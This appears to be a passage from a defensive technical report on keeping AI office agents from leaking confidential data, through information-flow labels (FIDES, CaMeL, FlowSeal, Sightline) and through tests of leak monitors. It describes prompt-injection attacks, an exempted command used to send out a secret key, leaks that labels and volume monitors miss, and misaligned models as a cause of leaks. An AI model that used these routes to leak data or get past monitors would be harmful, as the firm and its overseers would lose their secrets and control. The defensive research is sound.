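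Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. An email from outside counts as untrusted because it may contain a prompt injection, and anything that draws on an untrusted source is also untrusted. A rule can then stop the agent from, for example, following an untrusted email's instruction to pay an invoice.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that applies these rules to agents. Nobody can trace precisely how information passes through a language model, so the safe assumption is that everything in the conversation influenced whatever the model writes next. A single untrusted email would then restrict the agent for the rest of the conversation. To avoid this, FIDES can put restricted text into a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have a second, isolated model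 summarise it. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable with the labels of everything used to produce it.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 malicious ones that an attacker tries to insert through emails, files and web pages. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded when FIDES enforced its policies. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed without any attacks.

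| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES brought it back up to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 points to 16. Today's models would presumably do better still, but some of the failures were by design. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

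CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in the same spring, separates the work more strictly. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design. A privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and files but can't use tools. Special software runs the program and records which pieces of data came from which.

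For example, a user might ask the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and prepares the message. An outsider could have written the email, so the system treats the extracted address as untrusted. If the user doesn't already trust that address, the system can ask them before sending the message. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, but his version lacked this tracking, so an attacker could have made the quarantined model return the wrong address.

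*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its completion rate on the banking tasks, so the first result is too generous for a firm that needs those checks.

### Whom the system trusts

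AgentDojo tests only for hostile text, one of the four ways the office agent might leak. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state that FIDES, CaMeL and their own system all trust the user and the planning model. They use the same policies as Costa and colleagues. Their rule for outgoing data allows a message if every recipient is allowed to read it or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

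The second alternative lets a user release confidential data on purpose. If a dishonest employee asks the office agent to send the payroll file to a supplier, the system would send it, because no untrusted text is involved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists trust in the user's initial request among CaMeL's gaps.

A firm that worries about its own staff should drop the second alternative and check the recipients every time. The check would then also cover honest mistakes and misaligned models, because it runs outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this arrangement, in which security depends on the labels and the software that enforces them, not on how the model behaves. The stricter rule would probably block more legitimate work than the figures for FIDES suggest.

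### Leaks the labels miss

Even strict labels can miss what an agent's choices reveal. Suppose the office agent sends the same standard order for steel every month. One month it reads the board's plans to close Leeds and doesn't send the order. No text from the board's file has left the firm, but the supplier has still learned something from the missing order. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES controls only explicit flows, where the data itself moves, and that it doesn't cover timing or packet size either.

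A stronger guarantee, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider can observe depends on the secret. Costa and colleagues considered this too restrictive, because it would in effect bar an agent from using any outward-facing tool once the agent had read a secret.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in CaMeL. Suppose a program changes a marker only when an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the marker keeps its public label even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. Early work on information-flow control already described this problem. The software around CaMeL also retries blocked programs without tracking what each attempt reveals, so a secret could leak one bit at a time.

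Their own system labels every value and has a machine-checked proof that it satisfies a form of noninterference. The theorem does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. With its checks always on, an agent built in the system completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. This suggests that the guarantee need not reduce an agent's usefulness as much as Costa and colleagues feared, although banking is only one of AgentDojo's four settings.

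The rules can also be too narrow. *CaMeLoT* (2026) objects that CaMeL's policies apply to one moment at a time. It proposes checking a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events.

The check also has to cover every route by which data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which hidden text in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to send out a secret key. The data left through a network-testing command that the developers had mistakenly exempted from human approval. Labelling the key could have stopped this leak only if a check covered that command.

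### Label creep

The main objection to information-flow control is label creep. Once an agent has read a secret, the system treats everything the agent writes afterward as secret. After opening the payroll file, the office agent can't even send the supplier "Thank you for your order."

Suppose the agent handles its 50 daily emails in one long conversation, and each email has a 5% chance of requiring a confidential file. The chance that it can still write freely after n emails is

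(1 − 0.05)^n

which falls below half after 14 emails and is about 8% at the end of the day.

Starting a new conversation for each email removes most of this problem if the agent keeps no notes. *Ghost in the Agent* describes an agent that saves a confidential forecast to its memory and copies it into a report in a later session. A system that tracks labels only while a session runs would have lost the forecast's label by then. The firm therefore has to store labels with the agent's notes, and an agent that consults its notes for every email will soon be restricted again.

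Another reply is to divide the work among several agents, so that a secret restricts only those that receive it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (November 2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues tested how much this helps. They simulated more than 9,000 abstract tasks without using a language model. Each task had 4 to 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The simulation distributed the calls among the agents and marked some calls as sensitive. Any agent that made a sensitive call, or received information from an agent that had, counted as sensitive for the rest of the task.

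They compared several ways of connecting the agents. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other directly. In a star, all messages go through a central agent. They also tried a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks, and used an ideal layout, with only the links each task needed, as the standard of comparison. Their measure of loss was

loss = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

With four of 20 calls marked as sensitive, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3. Messages in these layouts pass through intermediate agents, which become sensitive too. The mesh did as well as the ideal layout, but the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Adding agents reduced the loss, as did giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents.

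No layout eliminated the loss, because a step that needs a secret result has to carry the secret's label, and the simulation had no way to remove a label. Its numbers are hard to apply to an office, since the tasks were random and a sensitive call causes no trouble if its result stays inside the firm, but the reason no layout eliminated the loss doesn't depend on those details.

The engineering firm could still gain a lot from two separate agents. One would read the board's papers but could not send email outside the firm, and the other would answer suppliers but could not open the board's folder. As long as nothing passes from the first agent to the second, this keeps the full guarantee and causes no label creep in the supplier's agent. But if answering a supplier requires information from the board's papers, the answer keeps their label, and somebody has to decide whether to remove that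 label.

### Judging the content again

That decision is called declassification, and most firms need it. For example, the engineering firm wants customers to receive its quotations, which it bases on confidential cost data.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, limits each release to a single use, one recipient and one exact text based on particular versions of the source files. If the agent changes a word, it needs a new release. A release for one email therefore can't cover another, but somebody still has to judge whether the text is safe to send.

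FIDES can record whether a piece of data is a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a fixed list or free text, and a policy can then release the short answers automatically. This is a sensible way to limit hostile instructions, because a "yes" can hardly contain a new command, but it protects secrets much less well. Whether the board would accept £35 million is a yes-or-no answer, and in the earlier example it was worth £2.5 million to the supplier. Costa and colleagues didn't use this feature in their tests. Garby and colleagues add that nobody looking at a particular run can tell whether such a release was harmless or a leak.

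#### Human approval

A person can make the decision instead, and labels reduce how often the system needs that person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different agents needed on AgentDojo. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and policies, so it can look for a way to do the task without breaking the policies. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

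| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

The ordinary agent asks for approval before every consequential action, while the others ask only when an action would break a policy. People who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading, so fewer requests should lead to more careful decisions.

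PRUDENTIA lets a user declare an untrusted email trustworthy, which can replace a series of approvals. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar option for confidential data. Whether it is right to release private information often depends on the situation, so they preferred to have a person approve each action.

Labelled information can then leave in a message only if a person approves it, so the protection depends on that person's judgment. If ten of the office agent's 50 daily emails drew on confidential files, one careful employee could check all ten. The approver shouldn't be the employee who asked for the email, and needs to see the source files as well as the message.

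#### A checker that sees the sources

A language model can also compare the message with its sources. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FlowSeal that does this. The data owner registers sensitive records and the people who may receive them, and the system tracks which of these records the agent has read. When the agent tries to send or share something, software outside the model checks the recipient. It allows the message if the recipient is approved and blocks it if the recipient is blacklisted. For anyone else, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed message, and answers "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't see the conversation, so it never reads a persuasive story told to the agent.

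The checker can therefore detect that a harmless-looking forecast about Leeds came from the board's file. Its task is also easier than a human approver's, because it only has to check whether the message reveals anything from the records, while the approver has to decide whether a secret is harmless enough to release. That makes it a good remedy for label creep, since "Thank you for your order" can go out, but a quotation based on confidential costs still needs the owner's permission.

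In tests with eight kinds of attack, agents with FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. An attack that disguised the request as ordinary teamwork obtained 52.2% of the items from an agent that had only written instructions to protect them, and 0.5% from an agent with FlowSeal. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a small test of another attack on live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% with the PrivacyChecker instructions of Wang and colleagues and zero with FlowSeal.

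FlowSeal depends heavily on its checker. When Shim and colleagues made the checker block every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless requests. When they made it allow every such message, the teamwork attack obtained 24.9% of the items. They prove that no registered record can leak to an unauthorised recipient unless the checker makes a mistake, but it sometimes misses paraphrases and may miss a secret spread over several messages. FlowSeal is also very cautious. When the owner was willing to consent, it delivered only 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested.

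### Estimating which inputs mattered

Some systems try to avoid unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced the output. If the agent had opened the payroll file but not used it, the reply to the supplier wouldn't need the payroll label.

*GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each part of the output depends on each labelled part of the input. Either a fixed threshold or a language model then determines whether the output is released.

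In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) identify which inputs influenced an output by using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. A model may attend to text without using it, so they trained Sightline on labelled examples to tell the difference. They set its threshold to miss about 1% of the inputs that influenced an output.

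Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels in tests on four open models, using prompts from software projects it hadn't seen in training. However, only 12% to 14% of the inputs in those prompts were unnecessary, so most labels would have stayed. Agents may benefit more because they accumulate a lot of text. In a replay of an agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the label creep, with an average miss rate of 3.9% per session.

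Xu and colleagues found that GIF does badly when the model's output is highly confident, because small changes to the input then hardly affect the output. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF ranked a real influence above an irrelevant input only 62% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sightline did so 91% to 96% of the time. This matters for selective leaks because a plain "yes" copied from the board's decision is typically a high-confidence output.

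When labels are estimated, there is no longer a guarantee that every leak carries one. If the office agent sent ten emails a day that drew on confidential files, then at a 1% miss rate, about one email every ten days would wrongly lose its label. That rate is an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones that Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold. A thief who can choose the wording of a request may well produce cases that don't. *Agent libOS* uses such estimates more carefully, only to block a message or refer it to a person, never to approve one.

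A firm can also use estimates to investigate afterwards, though that is too late to stop the email. *Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, which searches an agent's logs for links between what the agent read and what it did. NeuroTaint compares meanings and tests whether the agent would have taken the same action without a particular source, so it might connect the missing steel order to the board's plans. On 400 scenarios that its developers wrote, its F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES.

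### Files without labels

All these methods need somebody to label the data. The system that Garby and colleagues built treats anything without a label as public and trustworthy. If nobody had labelled the board's minimum price, the agent could email it to anyone without breaking a rule, and the proof of noninterference would still be correct. FlowSeal has the same weakness, because it protects only registered records.

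The opposite default is to treat unlabelled data as secret. That is much safer, but on the first day the office agent couldn't answer any question that required a file.

Existing records can supply many of the labels. AgentDojo came without any, so Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Under that rule, the office agent could quote a supplier's email back to that supplier but couldn't show it to a competitor. Shim and colleagues suggest also taking labels from document permissions, which would cover the firm's 100,000 files at once.

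Those labels would include any mistakes in the permissions. If an administrator had accidentally opened the board's folder to all staff, the label on the minimum price would allow all staff to read it. It would still keep the price from the supplier, who isn't on the staff. But the same restriction would also block delivery dates, drawings and everything else on the drive that suppliers need. The engineering firm may therefore find it easier to mark the files each supplier may see than to find and label every secret.

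## How should a monitor be tested against selective leaks?

The engineering firm could install any of these monitors and still not know whether it would stop an email that reveals the board's price for Leeds. Published tests often report high detection rates, but many of the thefts they test are much bigger and more obvious than that email.

Testing a monitor on a firm's recorded thefts leaves out the thefts that went undetected. Suppose a firm has suffered ten bulk thefts and ten selective leaks, and its volume rule caught only nine of the bulk thefts. Its records contain only those nine. A new volume rule tested on those records may well catch all nine, a detection rate of 100%, even though it would have missed every selective leak.

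Researchers rarely see even the recorded cases, because companies are reluctant to share logs of what their employees do. *Insight into Insiders and IT*, a survey by Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018), identifies only one real-world dataset for this kind of research, the emails of about 150 people at Enron. Most researchers therefore test their detectors on invented thefts.

### Simulated thefts

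CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most widely used test data with the company ExactData for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Glasser and Lindauer describe in *Bridging the Gap* how they simulated 500 days of computer logs from a large organisation. The software gives each imaginary employee friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, all of which affect the logs. For example, an employee whose colleagues lose their jobs becomes less satisfied and less punctual.

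The designers then added a few malicious insiders, whose stories they wrote with counter-intelligence experts. Of the five in version 6.2, one uploads data to WikiLeaks, one copies files to a thumb drive before leaving, one emails files home over three months, and one uploads documents to Dropbox after a round of layoffs. The fifth steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming email to the whole company.

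These stories suit rules that count activity. *ADSAGE* (2020) quotes CERT's description of the employee with the thumb drive, who uses it "at markedly higher rates than their previous activity". That increase is a very clear signal for a rule that compares people with their own baseline. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), the 70 insiders in version 4.2 carry out 7,316 malicious actions, or about 105 each. The office agent could leak the Leeds price with two actions, by opening a file and sending an email.

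The data also contain no secrets worth selecting. Glasser and Lindauer's software filled emails and web pages with random words from Wikipedia articles on chosen topics, and in later versions with whole sentences. A monitor that understands content would gain very little from reading this text, so the data can't be used to test whether it would catch a selective leak.

Version 4.2 also has far too many malicious insiders, with 70 among 1,000 users compared with five among 4,000 in version 6.2. If a detector catches 90% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1% of honest users, about 87% of its alarms are real on version 4.2, but only 10% on version 6.2. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2 and less than a quarter used version 6.2.

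*Predicting Malicious Insider Threat Scenarios Using Organizational Data and a Heterogeneous Stack-Classifier* (2019) uses the easier version because version 6.2 has only one example of each threat, and five thieves are too few to measure a detection rate. A test can include a larger share of leaks than is realistic, because testers can measure the detection rate on many planted leaks and the false-positive rate on ordinary activity, then calculate the precision for whatever share of leaks the firm expects.

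Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that they had no comparable real logs, so they chose most of the settings for their synthetic data without evidence. They explain that such data can confirm that a detector finds the heaviest 0.1% of USB drive users, but can't show that those users are more likely to be malicious.

Language models now make better simulations possible. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses AI agents to play the 20 employees of an organisation for a month, and some of them carry out attacks based on real cases. Five experts gave the logs an average of 4.20 out of 5 for realism, compared with 1.78 for CERT's. Four existing detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT's data, but only 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. Detectors trained on CERT's data often flagged nearly all honest activity in other data. But the new data are no closer to a selective leak, because about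 a fifth of the 25 billion log entries belong to attacks.

### Planted thefts in real activity

Testers can also hide invented thefts among the activity of real employees. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues used this approach to test PRODIGAL, a collection of detectors they built for the same DARPA programme. Their logs covered about 5,500 employees of an unnamed company and recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, including emails, instant messages, file use, printing and web browsing.

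An independent team led by CERT planted the simulated thefts. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) explains that the team wrote the thefts as episodes of a fictional crime series. They picked real employees whose jobs and habits suited the characters, and blended the characters' actions into those employees' logs. The PRODIGAL researchers received the answers only after they had produced their results.

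In the main story, three colleagues plan over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. In September 2012, 13 employees had planted activity across 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day).

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious user-day above a random innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One of PRODIGAL's general anomaly detectors scored 0.970 in September. Another detector, designed to find a small group with a leader, scored 0.806, even though the planted story was close to that pattern. The detectors' order changes if staff can examine only the most suspicious user-days.

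| User-days staff can examine in the month | Planted days found by the general detector (AUC 0.970) | Planted days found by the specialised detector (AUC 0.806) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 500 | 3 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

The general detector is better only if staff can examine thousands of user-days a month, and 5,000 a month is more than 160 a day. A buyer who compared the two AUC figures would probably choose the wrong detector.

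The planted story also largely determined which of the simpler detectors did well. The detector for unusual copying to removable drives did well because the thieves in the story copied files that way. The one that looked at web activity scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, because the thieves hardly used the web. Senator and colleagues conclude that "the metrics are only as perceptive as the ground truth they employ".

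They also had to treat all the real activity as innocent. If one of the 5,500 employees was leaking secrets, a detector that flagged the leak would have been marked down for a false alarm. This is more likely to penalise detectors that are good at finding small leaks, since the company would probably have noticed a large one.

Planted cases can also stand out for reasons unrelated to theft. In *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, Greitzer and Ferryman describe adding texts by six notorious people, including Aldrich Ames, Adolf Hitler and the 18th-century traitor Benedict Arnold, to the emails of 167 employees. The six ranked highest for neuroticism, but Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge that the texts obviously differed from the emails in format and period. A test of AI agents could go wrong in the same way if one model wrote the leaks and another wrote the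 honest emails, because a detector might learn to tell the two models apart instead of detecting leaks.

### The same secret at different sizes

A better test for the engineering firm would start with one secret, such as the board's exact minimum price for Leeds, which was worth £5 million to the supplier in the earlier example. The testers would write several leaks of different sizes that all reveal this price. If the monitor caught a smaller share of the small leaks, it couldn't be because they were less harmful.

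The table shows how well a limit of 24 MB a day would work for the office agent if the agent's daily email volume follows a bell curve with an average of 12 MB and a standard deviation of 4 MB.

| What the agent leaks | Size | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole archive | 50 GB | 100% |
| The 20 documents about Leeds | 10 MB | 31% |
| Ten pages of notes | 30 KB | 0.138% |
| One sentence with the price | Under 1 KB | 0.135% |
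| Nothing | 0 | 0.135% |

The alarm is almost exactly as likely to go off when the notes or the sentence leak as on a day with no leak. But if the testers leaked the archive nine times and the notes once, they would report an overall detection rate of about 90%, so they should report the rate for each size separately.

They should also report how much harm the monitor prevents:

harm prevented = total harm of the leaks stopped in time / total harm of all the leaks

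Suppose a monitor stops nine bulk thefts, worth £10,000 each, of old brochures and drawings, but misses the email with the price. It has detected 90% of the leaks but prevented 1.8% of the harm. The harm figures are estimates, so the firm should publish them with the result.

The words "in time" matter because some monitors add up a whole day's traffic. If a price leaks in the morning and the alarm goes off that evening, the monitor has detected the leak but not prevented it. The board might still limit the damage by postponing the sale, and the testers could count that as partial prevention.

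### Honest agents and busy staff

Each leak in the test also needs a similar but legitimate transfer to compare it with. For example, one agent could read the 20 documents about Leeds and send ten pages of notes to the supplier, while another reads the same documents and sends similar notes to the firm's lawyers at a director's request. A monitor that flags both, or neither, doesn't distinguish the leak from ordinary work.

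The test should include honest agents that read very widely, such as the search agent when it rebuilds its index. Otherwise a monitor could do well just by flagging every agent that reads a lot. Testers should list false alarms by type of job, because ELICIT, the system that monitored employees for need-to-know violations, flagged administrators far more often than anyone else.

Every monitor should then be allowed the same number of alerts, for instance the 50 a day that one person can check. Only leaks among those 50 count as detected. A member of the security team who doesn't know which leaks are planted should check the alerts. If an alert shows only that the agent sent 40 KB on a Tuesday afternoon, that person may well dismiss it, and the firm would have lost the secret despite the alert.

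Greitzer and Ferryman suggest a way to keep measuring a monitor in use, when nobody knows how many real thieves there are. Reviewers receive a shuffled list of people the monitor flagged and people chosen at random from the rest. In their example, the reviewers find 24 of 50 flagged people suspicious, and one of the 50 others. They call the ratio of the two rates, here 24, the enrichment ratio. Checking whether the alerts are worth reading this way takes little work, but the ratio is a poor measure of missed leaks, because if one transfer in a million is a leak, a random sample of 50 transfers will almost never contain one.

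A team that didn't build the monitor should write the test leaks and keep them secret until the results are in. The leaks should cover all four causes: mistakes, dishonest users, hostile text and misaligned models. AI control evaluations test safeguards on the assumption that the model may be working against them, and Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that such testing found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The firm should use invented secrets and send them only to addresses it controls, so that a missed leak does no harm.

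### How many leaks are enough?

ELICIT's 16 detections in 19 days are compatible with a wide range of true detection rates. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. Its lower end is the rate p at which 16 or more detections would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σ (k = 16 to 19) C(19, k) p^k (1 − p)^(19 − k) = 0.025

Here C(19, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 19. The solution is about 60%. The same calculation for 16 or fewer detections gives an upper end of about 97%. A result of 160 out of 190 would give the same rate but a much narrower interval, about 78% to 89%.

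Even the wider interval wrongly assumes that the 19 days were independent. They came from six runs, and a detector that misses a thief one day is likely to miss the same thief the next. For example, the two days on which ELICIT missed the software theft were in the same run. If we count runs instead of days, ELICIT detected five thieves out of six, and the interval is 36% to 99.6%.

A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. If a monitor misses a share m of leaks, its chance of catching all of n independent leaks is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that a perfect score can't rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

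m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Leaks in the test, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A miss rate of 5% would be serious for an agent that works every day. An employee who used the agent to try to leak one secret a day would more likely than not get at least one past the monitor within 14 days.

These numbers apply to each size of leak separately, so a test that needs 300 leaks per size needs 1,200 to cover four sizes. A language model could easily write that many, but they wouldn't all be independent. If the testers word each of six secrets in ten ways, and the monitor recognises a secret in either every wording or none, the 60 leaks amount to only six independent trials.

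Honest activity is much easier to collect. The firm can run a new monitor on its ordinary traffic of 1,000,000 transfers a day without acting on the alarms. If the monitor raised no alarms in one day, the same formula would put its false-positive rate below about three in a million, assuming the transfers were independent. There could still be about three false alarms a day, compared with at most one real leak.
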